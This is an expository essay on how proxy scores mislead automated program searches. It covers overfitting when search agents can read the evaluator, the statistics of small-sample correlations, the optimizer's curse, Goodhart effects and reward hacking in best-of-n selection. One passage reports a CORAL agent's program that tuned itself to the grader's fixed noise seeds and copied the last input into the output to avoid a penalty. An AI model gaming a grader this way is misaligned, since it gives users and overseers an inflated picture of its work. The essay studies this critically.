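The evaluator used five fixed signals. The researchers ran three set-ups: CORAL with one agent, CORAL with four agents, and their own system, EvoTrias. In CORAL, coding agents direct the search themselves. The researchers ran each set-up three times with access to the evaluator's code and three times without. They scored each final program on the five original signals, on 25 new signals of the same types, and on 20 signals that also included new types and new kinds of noise. The table gives the change in average score when the search could read the evaluator.

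| System | Original signals | New signals, same types | New types and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL, four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

Access to the evaluator raised the original score by 0.093 on average. A little over half of that gain remained on new signals of the same types, and about a tenth remained on the shifted data. Someone who saw only the original scores would have chosen the programs from the exposed searches every time, but in two of the three set-ups those programs did worse on the shifted data.

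One of CORAL's programs shows how this happened. It sorted each incoming signal into one of the evaluator's five types and applied a filter tuned for that type. According to a comment in the code, the tuning was for "the grader's fixed seeds", the numbers that determine the random noise. The program also set the last output equal to the last input, which removed one of the evaluator's penalties. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the shifted ones. A program from a protected EvoTrias search instead estimated the noise from each signal, and it scored 0.719 on the original signals and 0.730 on the shifted ones.

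However, reading the evaluator can also help, because its code shows what the task is and how the score works. This may be why the single-agent version of CORAL improved on all three sets. With three runs per condition, the losses of 0.020 could be due to chance. The prompts in the exposed searches also directed the agents to the evaluator's code, so the experiment measures the combined effect of access and encouragement.

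Google Cloud advises putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. This makes less difference when the user wants only one answer. When Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison on packing 26 circles into a square, access changed the score by less than 1%. The packing doesn't have to work on new cases, so overfitting isn't a concern.

### The limits of a held-out test

The user runs a held-out test on the winning program after the search ends, so the result cannot guide the search towards a better program. If the winner fails, the user knows to reject it, but the search may already have discarded the programs that would have passed.

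Testing the runner-up, or running more searches and comparing their winners on the held-out cases, makes those cases part of the selection. Suppose 20 programs each solve 70% of all possible problems, and the user tests them on the same 100. If their errors are independent, the best scorer will solve about 79 on average. That score overstates its true 70% rate, even though no program was written with knowledge of the test.

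Fresh cases avoid this. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires each candidate to be final before the researchers draw a new sample to test it, and adjusts for the number of candidates tested. When cases are scarce, researchers can instead reveal less about the results. In Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a contestant sees a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. The possible error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root.

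*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the counting argument to a search that uses the same evaluation cases in every round. The language model learns only which candidate the system accepted, if any. The system requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows, which keeps the probability of making any mistaken acceptance during the search at or below a chosen limit. In an experiment with 200 rounds and up to eight candidates per round, none of the changes it accepted were false improvements, compared with up to 20.7% for other methods.

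This protection makes small improvements harder to detect. Suppose there are 10,000 pass-or-fail cases, a new program and the current one differ on 10% of them, and the allowed error probability is 5%. Under the researchers' formula, the system can reliably detect an improvement of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round, but by round 50, after five acceptances, the improvement has to be about 2.9 points. Even so, their final programs were within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

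All of these methods assume that the held-out score measures the right thing. A held-out test scored with the same proxy that guided the search can detect overfitting to the original cases, but not whether the proxy measures the wrong quantity. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in Janus by requiring a real evaluation before a program can become a parent.

*InferenceEvolve* could test its proxy because the researchers knew the true effects on the held-out replicates. On ACIC 2016, programs from searches guided by the proxy had twice the average error of programs from searches guided by the true effects. With data from real patients or trainees, the researchers could have computed only the proxy score on the held-out data, and the same programs might have passed that test.

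## What three, four or seventy-six data points can show

A correlation between proxy scores and true scores is often the first evidence available about a proxy. How much it can show depends on the number of independent programs in the sample. *InferenceEvolve* reports correlations of 0.97 on IHDP and 0.77 on LaLonde from four runs each, 0.50 on ACIC 2016 from three runs, and 0.99 on ACIC 2022 from 76 checkpoints. The three smaller samples are compatible with a very wide range of true correlations, and the 76 checkpoints provide much less evidence than 76 independent programs would.

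### Where 0.03, 0.23 and 0.67 come from

The usual test turns a Pearson correlation $r$ over $n$ programs into a t statistic,

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and looks it up in Student's t distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The same p-value follows from the probability density of $r$ for two unrelated scores, which is

$$f(r) \propto (1-r^2)^{(n-4)/2}$$

The statistician who published as "Student" inferred this formula from experimental data, and Fisher proved it in 1915 in *Frequency Distribution of the Values of the Correlation Coefficient in Samples*. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes its p-values from the same density. The formula is exact for any sample size, but it assumes that both scores are normally distributed and that the programs are independent of each other.

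With four programs the exponent is zero, so the density is flat. Two unrelated scores are as likely to have a correlation of 0.95 as a correlation of 0.05. The chance of a correlation at least as far from zero as $r$ is therefore

$$p = 1 - |r| \qquad (n=4)$$

which gives 0.03 for IHDP and 0.23 for LaLonde, as published.

With three programs the exponent is −1/2, and the density is highest at the extremes. Adding up the two tails gives

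$$p = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin|r| \qquad (n=3)$$

For ACIC 2016, $\arcsin 0.5$ is $\pi/6$, so $p$ is 2/3, or 0.67. Two unrelated scores would have a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, two-thirds of the time, and stronger than 0.7 half the time.

The table shows how strong a correlation has to be for a p-value below 0.05.

| Independent programs | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.997 |
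| 4 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.878 |
| 12 | 0.576 |
| 76 | 0.226 |

If the researchers had used all 12 proxy-guided runs on a benchmark, a correlation of 0.58 would have been significant.

### One failed run can produce a high correlation

The assumption of normality matters a lot with so few points. Here are four made-up runs, one of which went badly.

| Run | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.52 |
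| B | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98, so the formula gives a p-value of about 0.02. But nearly all of the correlation comes from D. Among A, B and C, the correlation is −0.5.

A permutation test shows how weak this evidence is. It pairs the four proxy scores with the four true scores in all 24 possible ways and counts how many pairings have a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. Five do, all among the six that pair the low proxy score with the low true score. The p-value is therefore 5/24, or 0.21, about ten times the value from the formula.

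Something like this could have happened on IHDP, where a sixth of the proxy-guided results were much worse than the rest. The researchers published the correlation of 0.97 without the four pairs of scores behind it, so readers can't check. A proxy that separates failed runs from good ones is useful, but a user who has already discarded the failures needs it to rank the remaining runs.

Ranks limit the influence of an outlier. In the example, the Spearman correlation is only 0.40. However, there are few ways to order a small number of programs, so even perfect agreement may not be statistically significant. Of the $n!$ possible orderings, one gives a correlation of 1 and one gives −1, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/n!$:

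| Programs | Possible orderings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 |

With three or four programs, then, no ordering can reach 0.05. The 0.03 on IHDP depends on treating the scores as normally distributed.

Standard software can hide this problem. By default, SciPy computes the Spearman p-value from a t distribution, which is accurate only above about 500 observations, according to the *spearmanr* documentation. In the documentation's example with six observations, the default p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. For five programs with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, the default p-value is 0.037, which many people would call significant, but the exact value is 0.083. Nian, Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 across five programs. Its exact p-value is 0.13, so they were right not to claim significance.

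### The range of correlations that fit the data

A small p-value is only evidence that the two scores are related, and few people would want a proxy that met only that standard. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) notes that a confidence interval may be more informative when the main interest is the size of the correlation.

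The usual method, also due to Fisher, first stretches the correlation onto a scale without limits:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale, the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, whatever the true correlation is. The 95% interval is $z \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and the inverse formula, $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$, converts its endpoints back to correlations.

For IHDP, $z$ is 2.09 and the standard error is 1. The interval on the stretched scale runs from 0.13 to 4.05, which corresponds to correlations from 0.13 to 0.999. The proxy could therefore be almost useless or nearly perfect. For LaLonde, the interval for the correlation runs from −0.74 to 0.995, so the proxy could rank programs in roughly the reverse order. For ACIC 2016, the standard error would be $1/\sqrt{0}$, so this method gives no interval.

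Even these intervals are rough. Bonett and Wright repeat F. N. David's 1938 advice to use the method for Pearson correlations only with at least 25 observations. The method also assumes that the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution, and Bonett and Wright point out that outlier-prone data can seriously distort the result when the scores are related.

The researchers describe the fidelity of their proxies as "benchmark-dependent but informative". The correlations alone don't support the claim that fidelity depends on the benchmark. On Fisher's scale, the correlations for IHDP and LaLonde differ by 1.07, with a standard error of 1.41. Two benchmarks with the same true correlation would show a difference of 1.07 or more about 45% of the time.

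Samples of four do vary this much in practice. To check his formulas, Fisher used 745 samples of four that "Student" had drawn from a population with a correlation of 0.66. In 108 of them, about one in seven, the sample correlation was roughly zero or negative. In about 176, it was above 0.9. Someone with only one of these samples could easily have concluded that the relationship was nearly perfect or nonexistent.

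### A large p-value does not show that a proxy failed

A good proxy could easily have produced the p-value of 0.67 on ACIC 2016, so that result doesn't show that the proxy fails there. Under Fisher's exact distribution, if the true correlation were 0.8, three independent runs would give a correlation of 0.50 or lower about 19% of the time and a p-value below 0.05 only about 11% of the time. With four runs, the chance of a p-value below 0.05 would still be only about 25%.

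SciPy's *Pearson's Correlation* tutorial explains that a Pearson correlation test cannot provide evidence that two quantities are unrelated. The reason to think the ACIC 2016 proxy failed is that every search guided by it did worse than the baseline.

Even a weak correlation can have a small p-value if there are enough data points. With 76 independent programs, a correlation of only 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.008. That would be strong evidence that the proxy is related to the true metric, but a proxy that weakly correlated would still often rank programs in the wrong order.

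### One significant result out of three

The researchers tested the combined proxy score on three benchmarks, and one result was significant. If the proxy were unrelated to the true score on all three, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would be

$$1 - 0.97^3 \approx 0.09$$

So if a good result on any of the three would have counted as a success for the proxy, the IHDP result is less surprising than its p-value alone suggests.

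The result can reasonably be defended as evidence that the proxy is related to the true score on at least one benchmark, but it is little evidence of how well the proxy will rank programs on a new dataset. The researchers had good reason to expect a positive correlation, so they could have used a one-sided test, which counts only positive correlations as extreme. That halves the p-value on IHDP to 0.015 and reduces the probability of such a result arising by chance on at least one of three benchmarks to about 4%. All three correlations were also positive.

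### How many programs are in 76 checkpoints?

The ACIC 2022 result, which compares the hit rate with true coverage, looks much stronger, with a p-value of $1.3 \times 10^{-67}$. The standard formula gives that value for 76 independent observations and a correlation of about 0.992, which rounds to the published 0.99, so the calculation counts every checkpoint as independent evidence.

A run has at most 20 checkpoints, so the 76 could come from as few as four runs. Many of them may also contain the same program. The *InferenceEvolve* website shows how the best program changes from one checkpoint to the next, so each checkpoint apparently stores the best program so far. In the one ACIC 2022 run that the researchers describe in detail, the search found a new best program at iterations 2, 14, 16, 22, 52 and 88. With a checkpoint every five iterations, the 20 checkpoints hold only six different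 programs:

| Found at iteration | Checkpoints that hold it | Number of checkpoints | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5–10 | 2 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 15 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 20 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 22 | 25–50 | 6 | 0.95 |
| 52 | 55–85 | 7 | 0.90 |
| 88 | 90–100 | 3 | 0.90 |

If the other runs were similar, the 76 checkpoints would contain about 23 different programs. Those programs aren't independent either, because later programs in a run often build on earlier ones.

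Repeating every observation equally often adds no new information and leaves the correlation unchanged, but it makes the p-value much smaller. If each of the four LaLonde runs appeared 19 times, the correlation over the 76 rows would still be 0.77, but the p-value would fall from 0.23 to below $10^{-15}$.

### The effective sample size

Statisticians have studied a similar problem in time series, where each observation resembles the one before it. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) compares activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. The two people's scans were unrelated, so a valid test at the 5% level should flag about six regions by chance, but the ordinary test flagged 40.

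One of the earliest corrections, which the statistician M. S. Bartlett proposed in 1935, replaces $n$ with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the autocorrelations of the two series, meaning the correlation between each value and the next one in the same series. If both are 0.9, then $ab$ is 0.81, and 76 checkpoints are worth

$$76 \times \frac{0.19}{1.81} \approx 8$$

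independent observations. The table shows what this does to the p-value.

| Autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample size | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | $10^{-67}$ |
| 0.5 | 46 | $10^{-40}$ |
| 0.76 | 20 | $10^{-17}$ |
| 0.9 | 8 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.008 |

The 0.76 in the table is the approximate autocorrelation of true coverage across the 20 checkpoints of the detailed run above. The researchers don't report the hit rate at each checkpoint, so using the same value for the hit rate is an assumption. Autocorrelation estimates from such short series also tend to be too low.

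The formula is only a guide here, because Bartlett derived it for two unrelated series in which each value depends directly on the one before, and the 76 checkpoints probably come from several runs joined together. Afyouni and colleagues found that corrections of this kind fail when the series are truly correlated, so an interval around 0.99 based on the effective sample size would be unreliable. But the association remains strong in every row, even though the published p-value overstates the evidence by dozens of orders of magnitude.

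### Two scores that improve together

Another problem is that a search is supposed to make programs better over time. Anything else that changes steadily during the search will then be correlated with quality, whether or not it measures quality.

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave the classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages in England that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95 across the 46 years. By the ordinary test, the odds against such a result by chance were many millions to one, but Yule considered it "simply sheer nonsense". The test assumes that each year is an independent draw from the same population, but both series fell for most of the period, so each year's values were close to those of the year before.

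Yule then showed how misleading a short stretch of data can be. He took two identical waves, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle, so that their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But over a very short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is almost always close to 1 or −1, and the true value of zero is the least likely result.

The detailed ACIC 2022 run has a similar trend. True coverage rose from 0.40 for the starting program to 0.90 for the final one. The iteration number has a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with true coverage across the starting program and the six later best programs. Because the iteration number contains no information about the intervals, a proxy's correlation means little unless it exceeds 0.87. A correlation of 0.99 is higher, but it comes from a different set of checkpoints.

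A fairer test would compare correlations within runs to correlations between runs, which *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) recommends when there are several independent runs. The researchers could pair the hit rates from one run with the true coverage from another at the same iterations. If those correlations were nearly as high as the ones within runs, a shared trend could explain most of the result. Shuffling the checkpoints within a run would not work because, as Yuan and Shou explain, it destroys the resemblance between neighbouring values and makes the shuffled correlations artificially weak.

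With four runs, there are only 24 ways to match the hit-rate series to the coverage series. Even if the correct matching gave the highest correlation, the p-value could not be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. The researchers may have used more than four runs, but with only four, a test that accounts for the structure of the data could not give a p-value near $10^{-67}$.

### Wide intervals contain almost anything

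The hit rate and true coverage are also connected more directly, because both depend on the width of the same intervals. The wider an interval is, the more likely it is to contain both the difference-in-differences target and the true effect.

Suppose four programs give identical estimates but report intervals of different widths. Their estimates typically miss the true effect by $20 and the target by $30, and both errors are normally distributed around zero.

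| Interval | Hit rate | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate ± $10 | 26% | 38% |
| Estimate ± $20 | 50% | 68% |
| Estimate ± $33 | 73% | 90% |
| Estimate ± $50 | 90% | 99% |

The Spearman correlation is exactly 1, even though the target is a poor substitute for the true effect. This shows only that wider intervals contain more values, whatever the target.

The search rewards a hit rate close to 90%, not the highest coverage, so it would select the ±$50 intervals using the proxy and the ±$33 intervals using the true metric. The proxy therefore leads to the wrong program despite the perfect rank correlation. To check this term, researchers need to know whether a 90% hit rate corresponds to 90% true coverage, which a Spearman correlation cannot show because it uses only ranks. They could plot hit rate against true coverage, or compare the difference-in-differences target directly with the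 true effect in each replicate.

### One validated part of a larger score

Even if the hit rate were an excellent measure of coverage, it is only one part of the combined score that guided the search.

The hit rate's influence on the loss depends on $\lambda$. With 30 training replicates, the hit rate makes up 70% of the coverage term, so its weight is $0.7 \times 0.25 \times \lambda$, or $0.175\lambda$. The table compares how much the loss falls when a program's hit rate rises from 0% to 90% with how much it falls when the program's average distance from the target halves, from $30 to $15.

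| $\lambda$ | Hit rate rises from 0% to 90% | Distance halves from $30 to $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.358 | 0.024 |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, even the largest possible improvement in the hit rate affects the score less than moving the estimates closer to the target does, so the hit rate's 0.99 correlation with coverage is weak evidence of what the search selects for. At $\lambda = 5$, the hit rate can dominate the score, and the correlation is much more relevant.

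The parts can also conflict, because wider intervals can improve the hit rate but worsen the width term. The weights determine whether the combined score correctly ranks two programs with different interval widths, so the researchers would have to validate the combined score itself.

### A better way to measure the correlation

More independent runs would be the most useful change. The table gives Fisher's approximate 95% interval for an observed Pearson correlation of 0.8.

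| Independent programs | Approximate interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 0.996 |
| 12 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 75 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

Putting the lower limit at 0.7 therefore takes about 75 independent programs. For Spearman correlations, Bonett and Wright recommend multiplying the variance on Fisher's scale by $1 + r^2/2$, which raises the number to about 98. For an interval with a total width of 0.2 around a correlation of 0.8, they give sample sizes of 56 for Pearson and 72 for Spearman.

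Nian, Jiang and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over 21 programs, for which the same method gives an interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.97. That is far more informative than a result from four runs, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because 20 of the 21 programs came from a single search.

Running 75 separate searches for one benchmark in *InferenceEvolve* would take 7,500 calls to a language model. The researchers estimate that their whole study, with 144 runs, took about 14,400. A compromise that needs fewer calls is to take several programs from each of a smaller number of runs. Scoring the saved programs on simulated data requires no additional calls.

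It would be better to choose different programs from across the range of proxy scores, with extra ones near the top, where choices between programs matter most in the search. Taking only the final programs would leave out most of the search, and a random sample would probably include many mediocre ones. The researchers should fix the selection rule before they see the true scores and report the correlation among the top programs separately, since a high overall correlation can hide mistakes there.

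Programs from the same run still aren't independent, so the interval has to take account of the runs. One way to do this is to resample whole runs:

1. From 12 runs, draw 12 at random with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the chosen programs from each run that was drawn, and compute the correlation.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

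If programs within a run are very similar, adding more of them barely narrows the interval. This method needs a reasonable number of runs, because four runs give only 35 different combinations to draw.

The runs should also use different data where possible. Within each benchmark and split, the researchers used the same division into training and held-out replicates for every language model and value of $\lambda$. If the proxy is unusually accurate on one set of five IHDP replicates, it will look good in every run that uses them. Repeating the comparison on new sets of replicates can reveal this problem, which resampling the existing runs cannot.

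Finally, it helps to decide in advance how strong the correlation needs to be. Suppose a user wants it to be at least 0.7, and 12 independent runs give 0.8 with an interval from 0.42 to 0.94. The true correlation could still be well below 0.7, so the user needs more runs before relying on the proxy. A test against zero would give a p-value of about 0.002, but that is evidence only that the correlation isn't zero.

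## Why a correlated proxy can fail once programs are selected by it

Suppose someone runs 75 separate searches and finds a correlation of 0.8 with a narrow interval. That correlation describes the programs they checked, but a search then selects the programs with the highest proxy scores, and those programs are not typical.

Selecting programs by a proxy can fail in two ways. The winner's true score may rise by less than its proxy score suggests, which happens with every imperfect proxy. Or the true score may fall as selection gets stronger, so the user would have done better to stop early. Imperfect correlation alone can explain the first failure but not the second.

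### Falling short

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n: a language model writes $n$ programs independently, and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Measure both scores in standard deviations above the average program, and suppose they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. A program's expected true score is then $r$ times its proxy score, so for the winner

$$E[\text{true score}] = r\,m_n$$

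where $m_n$ is the expected highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With 100 candidates, $m_n$ is 2.51. Someone who chooses by the true metric gets a program 2.51 standard deviations above average, and someone who chooses by a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 gets 1.25. To match what the true metric finds among 10 candidates, the proxy needs nearly 600. But $m_n$ always grows with $n$, so as long as $r$ is positive, more candidates mean a better winner on average.

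The winner's proxy score will tend to overstate its true quality. Suppose the true score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0. For a correlation of 0.5, the noise needs a standard deviation of 1.73. The best of 100 candidates by proxy then has an average proxy score of about 5, of which about 1.25 is true quality and the rest is noise. The noise averages about zero across all 100 programs, but it tends to be positive for the winner because the user picked that program for its high proxy score.

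James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the older term "winner's curse", from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. A standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. Here, multiplying every proxy score by 0.25 turns 5 into the correct 1.25 but leaves the ranking unchanged. Shrinking changes the winner only if some programs' scores are noisier than others.

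*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu et al., 2026) found a similar shortfall with simulated robots. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors selected one. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator raised it to 49.8%, so the flawed ones produced about half of that gain.

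### The correlation drops among the best programs

Noise that hardly matters across a whole archive can swamp the differences between good programs. In the normal model, a program's true score is $r$ times its proxy score plus leftover variation with variance $1-r^2$. A narrower range of proxy scores shrinks the part that the proxy predicts and leaves the rest alone. Let $u$ be the spread of proxy scores in a selected group, divided by their spread over all programs. The correlation within the group is

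$$r_u = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r=0.8$ and $u=0.3$, the correlation within the group is $0.24/0.646$, or about 0.37. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. If the scores in the group are also roughly normal, the share of pairs that the proxy orders correctly falls from about 80% to 62%.

When proxy scores are normally distributed, the scores of the top 1% of programs have a spread of about 0.31, close to the spread in the example. The table shows the correlation that remains within different groups.

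| Programs compared | Overall correlation 0.5 | Overall correlation 0.8 | Overall correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Most candidates late in a search are of this kind, because the loop generates them from high-scoring parents. A correlation computed over the whole archive, from the naive starting program to the winner, is therefore a poor guide for choosing between late candidates.

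A correlation measured after selection can also understate how well the proxy tracks the true metric over the whole search. The *InferenceEvolve* correlations for IHDP, LaLonde and ACIC 2016 come from final runs, after all the selection has happened. If the ACIC 2016 programs had 0.3 times the spread of all candidates, their correlation of 0.50 would correspond to about 0.89 over the whole search. With three data points this is only an illustration, but it is another reason not to read the 0.50 as a failure of the proxy.

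In the extreme case, proxy scores stop varying. To see what a badly chosen score would do, Zhang and colleagues ran one 3-SAT search that selected solvers by the share of 320-variable problems they solved. The starting solver could already solve most test problems at 453 variables, so its score at 320 had little room to improve. After 62 new solvers, the search still hadn't got past 453 variables. Two runs with a score written by experts had reached 640 and 1,280 variables after 56 new solvers.

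A falling correlation doesn't necessarily mean the search is doing harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with independent normal errors, the correlation among the top-scoring programs goes to zero, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that true quality keeps rising as this happens. This "benign" case holds even when the errors are related to quality, provided that the true scores vary more than the errors do.

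### Three proxies with the same correlation

Here are three made-up proxies. Each has a correlation of 0.90 with the true score.

- **Normal errors:** the two scores are jointly normal.
- **Rare bug:** true scores are normal and the proxy is exact, except that for one program in 1,000 a bug replaces the score with a random number between 10 and 20.
- **Bend at the top:** proxy scores are evenly spread, and the true score rises steadily with them over the bottom 95% of programs. Over the top 5% it drops steadily, until the program with the highest proxy score is as bad as the one with the lowest.

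The table gives the average true score of the winner, in standard deviations above the average program.

| Candidates | Normal errors | Rare bug | Bend at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.27 | −1.05 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 1.19 | −1.66 |
| 10,000 | 3.47 | 0.00 | −1.73 |

With 10 candidates, selecting by any of the three proxies helps. With 100, selecting by the proxy with the bend is already worse than picking a program at random. The bug matters only with more candidates, and it only brings the selected program back to average, because it affects good and bad programs alike.

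A validation study could easily miss either problem. A random sample of twenty programs has a 98% chance of including none with the bug, and the correlation in such a sample is exactly 1. The sample has a 36% chance of including none from beyond the bend.

### Rare, enormous errors

The bug is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, one whose chance of being very large shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as the true score plus an independent error, and analyze what happens when only programs above a rising threshold are kept. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true score, the average true score of the remaining programs returns to the average of all programs. If the error's tail is light enough and true quality has no upper limit, the average true score of the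 remaining programs keeps rising with the threshold.

A program can get an extreme proxy score because it is very good or because the proxy greatly overestimates its quality. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and unrelated to true quality, large overestimates are far more common than very good programs, so most of the selected programs are ordinary.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall when true scores lie between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. They also show that during the fall, the correlation between proxy and true scores among the top programs can turn negative. Suppose the proxy threshold is 10. A program with a true score of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and a program with a true score of 1 needs at least 9. Under a power law, the average overshoot is proportional to the error needed. If the error's density falls as $x^{-3.5}$, passing programs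 with a true score of 0 have an average proxy score of 16.7, which is higher than the 16.0 average for those with a true score of 1.

For this setting, they suggest that selecting a smaller share of programs than $\sqrt{1/r^2-1}$ can be counterproductive. At a correlation of $r = 0.9$, that share is the top 48%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of at least 0.99995.

It is unclear how often real proxies have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and serve as the proxy when developers train it. The scores mostly looked normal, which suggests light tails, though one test was ambiguous. By their theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't make true quality fall. Yet Leo Gao and colleagues had already measured such a fall with reward models in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think this happened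 because the errors depend on quality.

They give an example of how that can happen. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad programs, but for those within one standard deviation of average it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the programs with extreme proxy scores are middling ones with lucky noise. (The paper gives their average true score in the limit as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the top of the middling band, but either way it can't keep rising.)

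Selecting by a proxy can also produce programs far worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selection can be infinitely harmful if the error has its heaviest tail among the worst programs, even when the error's mean is zero and its variance is the same at every level of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends this work with an example in which large errors tend to occur with low quality. In that example, true quality falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So a user can't judge the danger only from how heavy the tail is.

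One way to limit the size of proxy errors in training is to squash the score into a fixed range. This doesn't help a search that keeps the top-ranked program, because squashing doesn't change the ranking.

### High scores that go with low quality

Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt to build a proxy that matched the true score except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. As the number of candidates grew, the true score of the answer selected by the proxy first rose and then collapsed.

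The same pattern appears when nobody has tampered with the proxy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer each question up to 512 times and let a reward model choose among the answers. The table compares accuracy at the number of answers that worked best with accuracy at 512.

| Questions | Best accuracy | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|---|
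| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Their explanation is that the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and a larger pool contains more unusual ones. To test this, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. An answer with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score. With a pool of 512 answers, accuracy rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BBH-Hard.

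When Yu, Wu and Block ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer, accuracy on BBH-Hard was 22.1%, higher than the reward model achieved with any number of answers. That fits their explanation, but typical answers may also be right more often for reasons unrelated to the proxy's errors.

Performance on some of the robot tasks also fell as the number of proposals grew. In one task, the robot had to hand over a soda while the simulator's predicted positions were noisy. Safe completion fell from 50% (five of ten attempts) with five proposals to 10% (one of ten) with 75 proposals. Khattar and colleagues selected this task because it showed the effect.

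In another, more convincing experiment, they took a fixed set of saved decisions and threw out every proposal that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. Among the proposals chosen from the rest, the number that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A filter based on the simulator's predictions can't catch these proposals, because the simulator predicts that they are safe.

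A proxy can correlate strongly with the true metric over many candidates and still select a poor one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user, with a proxy that underestimated how quickly the user becomes addicted. Over 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score. The version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539.

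### Leaving the region where anyone checked the proxy

Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same source, whereas a program search generates new candidates from the ones it selects, so the whole population shifts as the search runs. Liu and colleagues, who built Janus, showed how this shift can make a proxy fail, using green fluorescent protein, whose brightness other researchers had measured for many variants. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, froze it, and ran a search that changed the sequence to raise the predicted brightness. As the search moved away from the training data, the proxy's score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

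Program search has the same weakness as that search over protein sequences. The proxy has never been compared with the true metric in the new region, and the search moves toward the programs that the proxy overrates most. The million-parameter proxy for document identifiers failed in a similar way once programs could also change the training objective.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for reinforcement learning, where a policy chooses an action in each situation and receives a reward. The definition starts from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

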